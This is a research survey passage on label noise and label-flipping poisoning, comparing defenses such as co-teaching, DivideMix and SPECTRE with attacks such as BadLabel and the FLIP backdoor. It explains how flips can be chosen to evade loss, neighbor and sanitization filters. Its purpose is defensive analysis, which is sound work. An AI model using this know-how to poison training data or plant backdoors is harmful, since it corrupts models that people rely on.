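Han and colleagues tested co-teaching on symmetric noise and on pair noise, where every mislabeled example from a class receives the same false label. The table gives test accuracy averaged over the last ten of 200 epochs. The version of MentorNet they used selects low-loss examples with a single network. F-correction estimates how often each class is mistaken for each other class and uses those estimates to adjust the predictions.

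| Dataset and noise | Ordinary training | F-correction | MentorNet | Co-teaching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 50% symmetric | 66.1% | 79.6% | 90.1% | 91.3% |
| MNIST, 45% pair | 56.5% | 0.2% | 80.9% | 87.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 20% symmetric | 76.3% | 84.6% | 80.8% | 82.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 50% symmetric | 48.9% | 59.8% | 71.1% | 74.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 45% pair | 49.5% | 6.6% | 58.1% | 72.6% |
| CIFAR-100, 20% symmetric | 47.6% | 61.9% | 52.1% | 54.2% |
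| CIFAR-100, 45% pair | 32.0% | 1.6% | 31.6% | 34.8% |

Co-teaching did best under heavy noise, but F-correction beat it on both CIFAR datasets at 20 percent noise. Later methods reach much higher accuracy on the same datasets, so these results are now mainly of historical interest.

The noise rates also show a limit of the small-loss premise. With 45 percent pair noise, 55 percent of each class still has the correct label, so the correct pattern is in the majority. Han and colleagues keep the noise below 50 percent because above that rate no method can tell which pattern is correct without further assumptions. Even with a limit on the overall flip rate, however, wrong labels can outnumber correct ones in part of the data, as the earlier example of 60 flipped fake invoices showed.

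### Trimmed loss

Shen and Sanghavi apply the small-loss premise to the whole dataset with a single model. Their starting point is an old idea from robust statistics, the trimmed loss. For a chosen share α, the aim is to find both the parameters θ and the subset S of αn examples that together give the lowest total loss:

minimize over θ and S, with |S| = αn: Σ loss(model_θ(xᵢ), yᵢ) for i in S.

Finding the exact minimum is intractable in general, so their method alternates between two steps. It selects the αn examples with the lowest current loss from the full training set, then trains a model on that subset, usually from fresh parameters, before ranking the full set again. For CIFAR-10, they ran four rounds with early stopping, followed by four rounds of full training.

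Co-teaching keeps the same share of every batch, even if one batch contains many more wrong labels than another. Trimmed loss avoids this by ranking all the training examples together. Retraining from fresh parameters also removes what the previous model memorized, but a wrong label that stays in the selected subset can still influence the next model.

Shen and Sanghavi set α five percentage points below the true share of correct labels. On CIFAR-10 with 40 percent systematic errors, where all mislabeled examples of a class get the same false label, accuracy rose from 62.0 to 81.0 percent. A network trained only on the correctly labeled examples reached 90.1 percent. With 50 percent random errors, accuracy rose from 64.7 to 82.5 percent, compared with 89.3 percent for training only on the correctly labeled examples.

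Repeating the selection contributed much of the gain. On a small sample of MNIST with 40 percent systematic errors, accuracy was 66.7 percent without selection, 74.3 percent after one round and 85.0 percent after five. Trimming can lower accuracy when the data are fairly clean. With 10 percent systematic errors on the same sample, lowering α from 5 to 15 points below the true clean share reduced accuracy from 92.7 to 90.6 percent, below the 92.4 percent from ordinary training.

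They also prove a guarantee for linear regression that covers arbitrary corruption of the outputs, including values that an attacker has chosen. Each round at least halves the distance between the current parameters θₜ and the true parameters θ*, apart from an error term due to ordinary measurement noise:

‖θₜ₊₁ − θ*‖ ≤ ½‖θₜ − θ*‖ + error from measurement noise.

The guarantee requires the share of clean examples to exceed a threshold and α to be smaller than that share. It also requires every sufficiently large subset of the examples to constrain the model well in every direction. This last condition excludes data in which local flips do the most harm. If only a small group of examples determines how the model treats fake invoices, a large subset can omit that group and leave the model's treatment of fake invoices unconstrained. The theorem therefore doesn't protect a rule that depends on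 a few similar examples.

### DivideMix

Li, Socher and Hoi (2020), in *DivideMix*, keep the suspect examples in training but discard their labels. The method combines selection with semi-supervised learning, which trains a model on labeled and unlabeled examples together. It first trains two networks on all the data, for 10 epochs on CIFAR-10 or 30 on CIFAR-100. At the start of each later epoch, it divides the data again:

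1. One network computes its loss on every training example.
2. The algorithm fits a mixture of two normal distributions to these losses. One distribution should describe the correct labels and the other, with a higher mean, the wrong ones.
3. Each example receives a weight w, the probability that its loss came from the distribution with the lower mean.
4. Examples with w of at least 0.5 keep their labels. The rest become unlabeled.
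5. The other network trains on the divided data.

Even a label that passes this test does not count in full. The algorithm replaces it with a weighted average of the given label y and the network's prediction p,

refined label = w · y + (1 − w) · p.

For an unlabeled example, the algorithm averages the predictions of both networks to guess a label. It then sharpens the refined and guessed labels, which makes the most probable class more probable. Finally, it trains on blends of pairs of examples and their labels.

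The mixture removes the need to specify the noise rate, but some of the method's settings still depend on it. Li and colleagues raise the threshold on w from 0.5 to 0.6 at the highest noise level, and they use a small validation set to choose the weight given to the unlabeled examples.

The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10, averaged over the last ten epochs. Co-teaching+ is a later version of co-teaching that updates the two networks on examples where their predictions differ.

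| Noise | Ordinary training | Co-teaching+ | DivideMix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% symmetric | 82.7% | 88.2% | 95.7% |
| 50% symmetric | 57.9% | 84.1% | 94.4% |
| 80% symmetric | 26.1% | 45.5% | 92.9% |
| 90% symmetric | 16.8% | 30.1% | 75.4% |
| 40% asymmetric | 72.3% | Not reported | 92.1% |

The network can reach 75 percent accuracy with 90 percent noise because the correct label is still more than twice as common as any particular wrong one. Li and colleagues draw each replacement label from all ten classes, including the true one, so about 19 percent of the labels are still correct and each of the other nine classes gets 9 percent. An attacker who changed all the flipped labels in a class to the same wrong class would remove this advantage with far fewer flips.

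Using two networks to divide the data adds little accuracy. Li and colleagues compared a single network that divided its own data with one network from the usual pair, each predicting alone. On CIFAR-10, the network from the pair was 0.2 to 1.0 percentage points more accurate. Most of the method's advantage must come from its other parts, such as the use of unlabeled examples.

Asymmetric noise can make wrong labels hard to detect from their loss, even when the errors are not chosen to defeat the method. In one experiment, a fixed rule changed 40 percent of the labels in some classes to a similar class. The network fitted many of the wrong labels during the first ten epochs, so most losses were close to zero and the mixture model could not separate wrong labels from correct ones. Li and colleagues corrected this by penalizing overconfident predictions during those epochs.

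Refining and guessing labels can also spread a false rule. Suppose that 60 of the 100 fake invoices have flipped labels and both networks give every fake invoice a 0.6 probability of being legitimate. The flipped labels have a loss of 0.51 and the correct ones have a loss of 0.92, so the correct ones look more suspect. If the algorithm removes the 40 correct labels, it will guess "legitimate" with probability 0.6 for each. Li and colleagues' sharpening rule squares the probabilities and rescales them to sum to one, which gives

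0.6² / (0.6² + 0.4²) ≈ 0.69.

The networks then train on labels that favor the false class more strongly than their own predictions did. DivideMix therefore gives false labels to the 40 correctly labeled examples, which Co-teaching would only have skipped.

### BadLabel and flips that look clean

BadLabel targets the loss signal that all these methods use, aiming to make the losses of flipped and correct labels indistinguishable. It starts from a label-flipping attack on ordinary classification, scores each example against each class during training, and uses the scores to choose which labels to flip. The chosen flips form clusters far from the class boundaries, and networks can then fit the flipped labels before the correct ones. In the BadLabel paper's experiments, existing noisy-label methods lose a large amount of accuracy.

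A small model shows why clustered flips can have low losses. Suppose a group of examples shares the same features, and a two-class logistic model has one parameter z for that group. Let r be the share of the group with the false label, and σ(z) the model's probability for that label. Gradient descent changes z at a rate proportional to

r − σ(z).

The model starts at σ(z) = 0.5. The initial rate is −0.5 in a group with no flips (r = 0), which moves the prediction toward the true class, and +0.5 in a group where every label is flipped (r = 1). The model therefore fits the false labels as quickly as it would fit correct ones, and the two groups have identical losses throughout training.

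If random flips instead make up 20 percent of the group, the initial rate is −0.3, so the model still learns the true class, but more slowly. Once its predicted probabilities match the proportions of labels in the group, the loss is 0.22 for correct labels and 1.61 for flipped ones. The small-loss premise holds for these flips because most of the labels around them are correct.

An attacker can also flip groups of typical examples, which networks usually fit quickly, and leave ambiguous ones alone. The flipped labels may then have a lower average loss than the correct labels, as in the last column of the earlier table.

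The model ignores the fact that real networks share parameters between groups. Early in training, a network has mostly learned broad patterns, so it may treat fake invoices like other spam even if they are all labeled "legitimate". Their losses would then be high, and sample selection would drop them before the network learned the false rule. This gives selection some protection against small clusters of flipped labels, which methods that use fully trained models may lack. However, selection may also drop small groups of genuine exceptions, because their correct labels have high losses at first too.

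The flip rate therefore matters as much as the choice of flips. Studies of noisy labels commonly change 20 to 50 percent of the labels and sometimes up to 90 percent. At such rates, an attacker can mislabel a large part of a class in a consistent way, and a network learns that false pattern early. Poisoning studies often assume that the attacker changes far fewer examples. Shen and Sanghavi, for example, tested trimmed loss against backdoors by altering both the images and the labels of about 250 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training examples, or 0.5 percent. A large loss of accuracy at a high flip rate does not show that an attacker could cause similar damage with 1 percent of the labels. An attack on a narrow target might need far fewer flips, but average accuracy would be a poor measure of its success.

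An attacker using BadLabel does not need to know which of these defenses they will face, because Co-teaching, trimmed loss and DivideMix all rank examples by their loss. Flipped labels that go undetected in one ranking are likely to go undetected in the others. The attacker therefore has the middle level of knowledge described earlier.

### Robust DivideMix

The BadLabel paper also proposes a defense, Robust DivideMix. At each epoch, it perturbs the training labels adversarially so that the losses of flipped and correct labels separate again. It then selects a small set of mostly correct examples and uses semi-supervised learning for the rest, as DivideMix does. In the paper's experiments, this improved accuracy under several kinds of label noise, including BadLabel.

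This result shows that flips hidden from the ordinary loss can still be detected by measuring loss another way. But BadLabel chooses flips by attacking standard training, so it doesn't account for the perturbation that Robust DivideMix adds. An attacker who knows the defense could include the perturbation when scoring candidate flips and keep those whose losses still look normal. No one appears to have published such an attack, so the defense's resistance to it is unknown.

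### Selection methods since 2025

Yuan, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Sample Selection Against Label Noise by Cutting Mislabeled Easy Examples*, find that wrong labels are especially harmful when the model predicts them early in training. Small-loss selection is more likely to keep these than other wrong labels, so it can reduce the overall share of wrong labels and still keep the most damaging ones. Random noise contains some of these examples by chance, but an attacker could choose only flips of this kind.

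Other methods add evidence beyond the loss. *Combating Noisy Labels through Fostering Self- and Neighbor-Consistency* (2026) selects examples by the consistency of the model's own predictions and the consistency between neighboring examples. Under several kinds of noise, its method selected clean examples better than co-teaching's loss ranking, as measured by F1, which combines precision and recall. Flips in tight clusters could still defeat the neighbor comparison, as they can defeat nearest-neighbor relabeling.

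*XMix* (2026) builds on DivideMix and the related method ProMix, and uses features that a network has learned without labels. Flipped labels cannot distort these features, but they can still corrupt any later step that uses the labels. On CIFAR-10 with 10 percent asymmetric noise, XMix reaches 97.6 percent accuracy, and it improves most on DivideMix and ProMix at 80 and 90 percent symmetric noise. The synthetic benchmarks use symmetric and asymmetric noise, so these results provide little evidence of how XMix handles flips that an attacker has chosen to have low losses.

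*Rank-Variance Scores for Importance Sampling and Data Pruning under Label Contamination* (2026) comes closer to testing an adaptive flipper. Its attacker may change any share of labels below one half and plan the flips using a substitute model trained on clean data. The defender has no trusted set and never relabels. The defender trains several proxy models on the corrupted data and uses how much they disagree in ranking the examples to decide which examples to keep or how often to train on each.

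In one of that study's attacks, the attacker tries to evade the defense by flipping the examples whose margin (how strongly a model favors one class over the others) is least stable in the substitute model. The paper's description of this as a "first-order attempt" is fair because the attacker does not optimize the flips against the complete selection procedure. The attacker also has to choose the flips before the defender trains the proxy models, without knowing how those models will turn out. That uncertainty helps the defender only if the proxies respond differently to the flips, and a cluster of flips could teach them all the same false rule, as it can in cross-validation.

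## What a flipper who knows the defense can and cannot achieve

Having to pass the defense limits the harm an adaptive flipper can do, but damage to small groups of examples can be impossible to undo from the training data alone.

### The attacker's problem with a defense in it

Write S(y′) for the training set that remains after the defender sanitizes the labels y′, and w(S(y′)) for the model trained on it. The adaptive flipper wants to

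maximize over y′: the test error of w(S(y′)), subject to #{i : y′ᵢ ≠ yᵢ} ≤ p.

Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, state this problem for attackers who add examples. It is intractable, so they simplify it. They replace the error with a smooth loss, assume that the filter removes no clean examples, and require every poisoned example to pass:

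sᵢ(y′) < τ for every i with y′ᵢ ≠ yᵢ,

where sᵢ is the suspicion score of example i and τ is the threshold for removal.

In this version, the filter can only lower the attacker's best result. An attack that passes leaves the defender with the same training data as if there were no filter, so it would do equal harm to an undefended model. The attacker simply has fewer attacks to choose from. The size of the reduction depends on how closely suspicion tracks harm:

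- To pass a loss filter, the final model must fit the flipped labels, so the attacker has to use enough flips in one place to teach it a false rule.
- To pass a neighbor vote, the flips must sit in clumps, which leaves fewer places to attack with the same budget.
- A filter on the distance to the class center rules out many flips deep inside the true class, where Paudice and colleagues expected an aggressive attacker to strike.

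Koh and colleagues point out that assuming a filter removes no clean examples favors the defender, because an attacker might get the filter to discard useful data. This risk matters even more for relabeling, where flips that are close together can make the defense change correct labels. The most harmful set of flips may therefore include some that the defense catches.

### Attacks that pass five filters

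Koh and colleagues tested their attacks against five filters.

| Filter | Removes examples that | Does flipping a label change the score? |
|---|---|---|
| L2 | Lie far from the center of their labeled class | Yes |
| Slab | Lie far from that center along the line joining the two class centers | Yes |
| Loss | Fit badly in a model trained on all the data | Yes |
| SVD | Lie outside the main directions of variation in the data | No |
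| k-NN | Lie far from their fifth-nearest neighbor | No |

The last two scores, as the paper defines them, depend only on an example's features, so they can catch strange inputs but are nearly useless against flipped examples, whose features are real. This k-NN filter differs from the vote that Paudice and colleagues used, which compares labels.

The attacker knew the clean training data, the test set and the training procedure, and could add poisoned examples equal to 3 percent of the clean data. The defender used one of five filters at a time to remove the most suspicious 5 percent of each class, then trained a linear support vector machine (SVM). An attack's score was the lowest test error it caused across the five filters.

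| Dataset | Error without poisoning | Error with 3% added |
|---|---|---|
| Enron spam | 3% | 24% |
| IMDB film reviews | 12% | 29% |
| Dogfish photographs | 1% | 8% |
| MNIST, 1 against 7 | 0.7% | Little change |

The Enron and IMDB figures come from the strongest of three attacks, while the figures in the other two rows come from the only attack tried on those datasets. Koh and colleagues suspect that Enron and IMDB are easier to attack because they have more features and their classes are harder to separate with a linear rule, but leave the question open.

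The attacks worked for two reasons. They concentrated the poisoned examples in a few places, so that each one had close neighbors and the model was more likely to fit them. They also used a decoy, a model with high test error that still fits most of the clean training data. The attacker looked for poisoned examples that the decoy fits well and that pull training toward it. Without the decoy, the strongest attack on Enron reached only 10 percent error against the loss filter.

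The loss filter was also the defense most sensitive to what the attacker knew about the learner. It reduced the damage significantly when the defender trained with a single pass over the data or with a different loss function from the one the attacker had assumed. In these cases, the attacks remained effective against the other four defenses.

### What carries over to flips

Coordination and decoys both carry over to label flipping. A flipper can choose neighboring examples so that the false labels support each other, as in the earlier calculation with clumped flips. A flipper can also pick a wrong rule as a decoy and then flip only examples to which that rule gives the false label. These flips will have low loss if training ends near the decoy. BadLabel pursues a similar goal by choosing flips whose losses look normal.

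An attacker who can only flip labels cannot choose the features of the poisoned points, and much of the damage depended on that choice. Koh and colleagues prove that if an attack on a two-class linear SVM or logistic regression can produce a model, copies of two distinct poisoned points, one per class, can produce the same model with no more poisoned examples in total. The theorem requires a fixed filter that accepts a convex region for each class, meaning that every point between two accepted points of the same class is also accepted.

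The proof relies on the fact that poisoned examples affect a trained model of this kind only through the sum of their gradients. In an SVM, an example that affects the model pulls it in the direction of its own features, so several examples with the same label have the same effect as copies of their weighted average. If the accepted region is convex, that average also passes the filter. A flipper can't rely on replacing examples with their average, because the average of several real emails is usually not an email in the training set.

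Koh and colleagues also tried an attacker who could add only mislabeled copies of real test emails. When this attacker added 3 percent to the Enron dataset and the L2 filter was the only defense, test error rose by about 2 percentage points. Their main attacks raised it by 15 to 20 points, even with more filters in place. They conclude that once a defender sanitizes the data, an attacker needs control of the features to do a lot of damage with few examples.

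This is good evidence that flips are weaker at a budget of 3 percent, but it comes from a single heuristic attack on one dataset. The attacker added examples instead of changing labels in place, so all the correctly labeled emails stayed in the training set. The experiment also measured only average test error, not the effect on any one kind of email.

### When two true rules explain the same labels

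When an attack targets a small subgroup, the defender faces a limit that no choice of filter removes. Suppose a training set of 1,000 emails includes 60 from one unfamiliar online shop, and the attacker can flip 30 labels. If the shop is a scam, all 60 emails are spam, and the attacker relabels a random 30 as legitimate. If the shop is genuine, all 60 are legitimate, and the attacker relabels a random 30 as spam. Either way, the defender sees a random half of the shop's emails labeled spam and the rest labeled legitimate, so the labels can't show which case is true.

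In both cases the defender sees 60 emails from the shop with a random half labeled spam. The argument that no defense can tell the cases apart has four premises:

1. **The attacker can choose which labels to flip.** The budget of 30 has to cover half of this particular subgroup.
2. **The choice within the subgroup leaves no pattern.** A random half satisfies this even if the 60 emails differ from each other.
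3. **Both rules are possible.** Neither the other 940 emails nor anything the defender knows about email favors one of them.
4. **The defender has only the training set.** There are no verified labels from the subgroup and no record of who supplied each label.

Given these premises, every possible training set is as likely in one case as in the other. Any algorithm, including one that relabels, filters or selects examples first, therefore behaves the same way in both. If it classifies the shop's mail as spam, it is right in the first case and wrong in the second. Its errors on these emails total 60 across the two cases, so in at least one case it makes 30 or more on average. More computing power or a better feature space would not help.

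The defender can still see that the labels in the subgroup conflict and ask a person to check. An attacker with 30 flips can avoid even that by choosing a subgroup of 30 and flipping every label in it. The table shows how subgroup size matters when the defender knows the budget is 30.

| Examples in subgroup | False and true labels after 30 flips | Flips needed if the false rule were true | Could the false rule be true? |
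|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 30 and 0 | 0 | Yes |
| 60 | 30 and 30 | 30 | Yes |
| 61 | 30 and 31 | 31 | No |
| 100 | 30 and 70 | 70 | No |

A defender can limit the attacker by recovering the true label of a subgroup with more than 2p examples, where p is the attacker's budget. To do this, the defender must know p, recognize the subgroup, and know that all its examples truly have the same label.

A trusted set removes the fourth premise. One verified email from the shop is enough to tell the cases apart, and a random trusted set of 50 emails has a 95 percent chance of including one. The attacker can respond by dividing the budget among three subgroups of 20, with 10 flips in each. The trusted set then has a 36 percent chance of missing each subgroup, and the expected number of examples still in doubt rises from about 3 to about 22.

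The third premise no longer holds if the defender assumes that the subgroup is related to the rest of the data. A linear classifier, for example, cannot handle the shop's emails separately if they share most of their words with known scams. The other 940 emails then count as evidence against one of the rules. But if the shop is genuine and its emails only resemble scams, the same assumption makes the defender override correct labels.

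### Bounds on learning with malicious noise

A classical result in learning theory also relies on two explanations fitting the same data. In *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, Kearns and Li (1993) assume that each training example comes, with probability β, from an attacker who chooses both its features and its label. They show that, except in trivial learning problems, no algorithm can reliably reach an error rate below β/(1 − β), however much data it has. At β = 0.03, the limit is 3.1 percent.

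In the shop example, flipping 3 percent of the labels put 6 percent of the examples in doubt. Flips have a larger effect here because the flipper, unlike the attacker in Kearns and Li's model, can choose which examples to corrupt, and because each flip removes a correct label as well as adding a false one.

A short calculation gives a matching upper limit for a learner that picks the rule with the fewest training errors from a fixed set. Suppose the best rule makes e errors on the true labels.

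1. After p flips, that rule makes at most e + p errors on the altered labels.
2. The learner's chosen rule makes no more errors than that on the altered labels.
3. Undoing the flips adds at most p errors, so the chosen rule makes at most e + 2p errors on the true labels.

With 30 flips, the attacker can cause at most 60 extra errors on the training examples, and the disputed subgroup contains 60 examples.

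Koh and colleagues give the equivalent limit for added data. If a share ε of the whole training set is poisoned, such a learner's error rate on the clean part rises by at most ε/(1 − ε). For their Enron attack, this limit is 3 percentage points on the training data, yet the SVM's test error rose by about 21 points.

The difference arises because practical learners minimize a smooth loss, since minimizing the number of errors is computationally hard. The usual losses have no upper limit, so a few examples can change the model a lot. Koh and colleagues suggest trying bounded losses, but note that these make training harder and might let an attacker steer it toward a bad solution.

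### What certificates guarantee

A certificate is a proven limit on what any attack within a stated budget can do to a particular model and dataset, so the defender does not have to guess the attacker's method.

Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017) certify the whole test set at once. Losses are never negative, so the loss on clean data cannot exceed the combined loss on clean and poisoned data. They therefore look for parameters that keep the combined loss low even when every added example is the worst one that passes the filter. The resulting combined loss is an upper bound on the average loss that any attack passing the filter can cause on the clean training data, and approximately on the test loss.

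According to Koh and colleagues, this method certifies that the L2 and slab filters protect MNIST 1 versus 7, and to a lesser extent Dogfish, when the attacker adds little data. It gives no useful guarantee for Enron or IMDB. An attacker who adds a lot of data can also move the class centers that the slab filter relies on, and an attack that added 30 percent more data to MNIST raised test error by 39 percentage points. The certificate covers added examples but does not account for the correct labels lost to flipping.

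Rosenfeld and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing*, certify each prediction separately. In principle, the defender trains many models, each on a copy of the data in which every label has been flipped at random with probability q, and lets them vote. If a share v of the models agrees on the prediction, no r flips can change it as long as

r < ln[1 / (4v(1 − v))] / (2(1 − 2q) · ln[(1 − q)/q]).

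Random flips partly hide the attacker's, because changing r labels beforehand only slightly alters which noisy datasets are likely, and so only slightly alters the vote. With q = 0.4 and 99 percent of the models in agreement, the prediction withstands 19 flips. At q = 0.3, the same vote withstands only 4. More noise gives a stronger guarantee for a given vote but makes such agreement harder to reach, since at q = 0.4, 40 percent of the labels each model learns from are wrong. For linear least-squares classifiers, Rosenfeld and colleagues can calculate a bound on the vote without training the models.

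An exact certificate finds the smallest number of flips that would change a prediction. This is easy when the prediction is the sign of a weighted sum of labels,

f(x) = Σᵢ αᵢ yᵢ, with each yᵢ equal to +1 or −1,

and the weights αᵢ depend only on the features, as in least-squares regression. Flipping label i changes f(x) by −2αᵢyᵢ, so the attacker's best choice is to flip the labels that contribute most. Suppose f(x) = 0.60 and the five largest contributions are 0.10, 0.08, 0.06, 0.05 and 0.04. Four flips reduce f(x) to 0.02 and a fifth makes it negative, so the prediction withstands exactly four flips.

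Most models are not linear in the labels. *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (Sabanayagam et al., 2025) gives exact answers for very wide neural networks. It describes their training with a fixed measure of similarity between examples, which makes it possible to rewrite the attacker's two-level problem as a single optimization problem with integer variables.

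A certificate guarantees that a prediction is stable, but a stable prediction can be wrong, so the argument about two rules applies even with a certificate. If a prediction about the shop's mail withstood any 30 flips on the disputed training set, it would be the same whether the 60 clean labels were all "spam" or all "legitimate". The model would then have learned nothing from the subgroup even without an attack.

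### Training against a simulated flipper

FLORAL, the defense in *Adversarial Training for Defense Against Label Poisoning Attacks*, prepares the model for flips by adding some during training. It uses a kernel SVM, which classifies an input by a weighted vote of training examples. Each round has three steps:

1. Rank the training examples by their weight in the vote and take the top B.
2. Flip the labels of k of these at random. In the experiments, B was twice k.
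3. Adjust the weights by one gradient step to fit the altered labels.

The defense is meant to stop the model from depending too heavily on any one label. The paper proves that the weights settle at an equilibrium with the simulated flipper if they start close enough to that equilibrium and the steps are small. This result concerns training and does not limit the errors that a real attack can cause.

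The tests included two sanitization baselines: Curie, a filter that uses clustering to find suspect examples, and the neighbor relabeling of Paudice and colleagues. Moon is an artificial dataset with two features. The table gives test accuracy at the end of training, averaged over five runs.

| Dataset and share of labels flipped | Plain SVM | Neighbor relabeling | Curie | FLORAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
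| IMDB, none | 91.1% | 91.1% | 91.1% | 91.1% |
| IMDB, 25% | 88.9% | 87.7% | 88.9% | 89.0% |
| IMDB, 40% | 85.8% | 70.6% | 85.9% | 86.4% |
| MNIST 1 against 7, none | 99.2% | 97.7% | 99.0% | 99.1% |
| MNIST 1 against 7, 10% | 92.0% | 97.7% | 97.4% | 97.8% |
| MNIST 1 against 7, 25% | 74.1% | 79.5% | 82.2% | 83.0% |
| Moon, 25% | 71.7% | 72.1% | 69.7% | 76.8% |

Relabeling recovered most of the lost accuracy on MNIST with 10 percent of labels flipped. On IMDB with 40 percent flipped, it left accuracy 15 percentage points lower than with no defense, probably because flipped labels formed the majority in many neighborhoods, so the vote among neighbors changed correct labels to match.

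The relabeling baseline might have performed better with other settings. The paper tied the baseline's agreement threshold to the flip rate, requiring 75 percent agreement when 25 percent of labels were flipped, for example, and fixed the number of neighbors at 1,000 for IMDB. Paudice and colleagues had used a 50 percent threshold and tuned the number of neighbors.

FLORAL came first in most of these tests, but often by very little. On IMDB with 40 percent of labels flipped, the fine-tuned language model RoBERTa scored 77.2 percent, while a plain SVM trained on RoBERTa's internal features scored 85.8 percent. FLORAL's simulated flips added only 0.6 points to the plain SVM's score, so most of its advantage over RoBERTa came from using an SVM.

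None of the flips in the table were chosen to get past a defense. On IMDB, the flipped examples were the reviews that most influenced a language model, and on Moon they were the points farthest from a linear boundary. On MNIST, they came from the rule that FLORAL trains against, which probably favored FLORAL. That rule picks heavily weighted examples one at a time rather than as a coherent group. A flipper who knew this could concentrate on one subgroup, an attack the paper does not test.

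### Flips chosen again at every training step

The flippers discussed so far choose which labels to flip once, before training. *Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels* (El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi, 2025) studies a flipper who chooses again at every step of distributed training, in which many machines compute updates on their own data and a server combines them. A malicious participant controls a share k of the examples and may flip up to a share b of their labels, so at most a share kb of all labels is flipped at any step.

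The attacker sees the current model and wants the combined gradient to point away from the honest one, g. For a linear classifier with several classes, the label enters the gradient in a simple way. Changing the label of x from y to c reduces the agreement between the two gradients in proportion to

⟨g_c, x⟩ − ⟨g_y, x⟩,

where g_c is the part of the honest gradient that belongs to class c. These gains simply add up across examples when the server averages the updates. The attacker can therefore find the best false label for each controlled example, rank the examples by their gain, and flip as many from the top as the budget allows. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi prove that this is the best possible choice for a single step, though it may not be the best over a whole training run.

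On MNIST and CIFAR-10, these flips generally reduced accuracy more than the same number of random flips. They also worked on a small neural network and against the coordinate-wise median and the trimmed mean, two rules for combining updates that are meant to resist bad ones. In those tests, at budgets from 5 to 45 percent, the damage approached that of a well-known attack that sends false gradients directly. The false updates come from real inputs with valid labels, which may be why the robust rules do not remove them.

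For the same number of flips, an attacker usually did more damage when choosing from many examples than when limited to a few and free to flip them all. Wider access let the attacker pick more harmful flips. The risk therefore depends on how many labels an attacker could choose from as well as how many they could change, so a defender who estimates only the number of changes misses part of it.

These results apply less directly to label sanitization than to distributed training, because the two robust rules combine updates without examining any labels. The attacker also adapts the false labels to the model as it changes. But someone who poisons a stored dataset must choose one set of labels before training starts, and the defender can examine those labels as often as needed.

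## Detection scores, feature spaces and the retrained model

AUROC and AUPRC measure only how well a detector ranks labels, but a defender who examines a stored dataset needs a safe model. Researchers can test whether better rankings lead to safer models by using backdoors that an attacker plants by flipping labels alone.

### A backdoor made only of flipped labels

*Label Poisoning is All You Need* (Jha, Hayase and Oh, 2023) introduced the FLIP attack. The attacker first trains models on data with an ordinary backdoor, in which some images carry the trigger, then searches for labels that would push a model trained on clean images through similar parameter updates. The attacker flips the labels where this search most strongly favors a wrong class. The victim's training images never contain the trigger.

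In the main experiment on CIFAR-10, the trigger is a faint wave pattern meant to make the model classify a truck as a deer. Results are averages over ten trained networks.

| Labels flipped, of 50,000 | Accuracy on clean images | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92.4% | 0.1% |
| 150 | 92.3% | 12.4% |
| 300 | 92.1% | 54.9% |
| 500 | 91.7% | 87.2% |
| 1,000 | 90.7% | 99.4% |
| 1,500 | 89.9% | 99.8% |

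Most of the attackers described so far wanted to lower accuracy, but this one wants to keep it high so that nobody suspects the model. With 3 percent of labels flipped, accuracy on clean images falls by only 2.5 percentage points, while the model classifies nearly every truck with the trigger as a deer. The attack's success depends heavily on which labels are flipped. When Jha and colleagues flipped the labels of 1,500 randomly chosen images from the source class, the attack success rate was only 23 percent.

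The table also suggests how much a defender has to remove. Cutting the number of flips from 1,500 to 1,000 barely weakens the backdoor, while cutting it from 500 to 150 removes most of the backdoor's effect. The comparison is rough because the smaller attacks use the flips that FLIP ranks highest, whereas a defense leaves whichever flips it missed.

### SPECTRE and related filters

Jha and colleagues tried three filters that search the internal features of a model trained on the poisoned data. With 1,500 flips, a filter based on k-means clustering left an attack success rate of 86.3 percent, and one based on principal component analysis left 79.4 percent. The third, SPECTRE, which they recommend to practitioners, reduced the rate to 1.7 percent and raised clean accuracy to 91.5 percent.

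SPECTRE works on one labeled class at a time. It estimates the mean and covariance of the class's features with robust statistics, which a minority of poisoned examples can shift only slightly. It then rescales the features so that clean examples vary about equally in every direction. Any direction that still varies too much probably contains poison. As *Towards a Defense Against Federated Backdoor Attacks Under Continuous Training* (2022) sets out, the score of an example with rescaled features h is

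score = hᵀQh / Tr(Q),

where the matrix Q gives more weight to directions with excess variation and Tr(Q) is the sum of its diagonal entries. The defender removes the highest-scoring examples.

According to the comparison of filters in *Backdoor Secrets Unveiled* (2024), the original rule removes 1.5 times the share of poisoned examples. A real defender does not know that share. SPECTRE's success also varies between attacks. *Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation* (2023) tested it against a different backdoor and found that it worked on some datasets but could not separate poisoned from clean examples on CIFAR-10.

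### One neighbor test in several feature spaces

Dey and Islam ask whether such filters struggle because of the test they apply or the features they apply it to. They reproduced the FLIP attack with 1,500 flips and a ResNet-32, a small image network. Their truck-to-deer attack had a 99.7 percent attack success rate, in line with the original. They also attacked three other class pairs, including dog-to-cat.

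Dey and Islam then ran the same neighbor test in different feature spaces. An image's suspicion score is the share of its 20 nearest neighbors that have a different label. One set of features comes from DINOv2, a public image encoder that other researchers trained without labels. Dey and Islam kept its parameters frozen rather than adjusting them to the poisoned dataset.

| Source of the features | AUROC, dog-to-cat | AUPRC, dog-to-cat | AUPRC, truck-to-deer |
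|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-32 trained on the flipped labels | 0.546 | 0.05 | 0.26 |
| Frozen DINOv2 | 0.967 | 0.35 | 0.61 |
| ResNet-32 trained on correct labels | 0.995 | 0.86 | 0.97 |

Random scoring would give an AUROC of 0.5 and an AUPRC of about 0.03. On dog-to-cat, the neighbor test is therefore almost useless on the poisoned model's own features. To fit a dog labeled "cat", the network has to move that image's features toward those of real cats. Its nearest neighbors are then mostly cats, whose labels match the false one. Jha and colleagues had already observed flipped examples merging with the target class in this way.

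The last row is a control network with the same architecture, images, training recipe and number of features as the poisoned network, but trained on different labels. Its high scores show that a small supervised network can produce good features for finding wrong labels, which points to the flipped labels as the cause of the poisoned network's poor features.

The control is also generous, because the network learned the true label of every image it later helped to check. Dey and Islam did not include a network trained on the flipped data without the image being checked. Such a network would separate the effect of memorizing one false label from the effect of learning the attacker's overall pattern.

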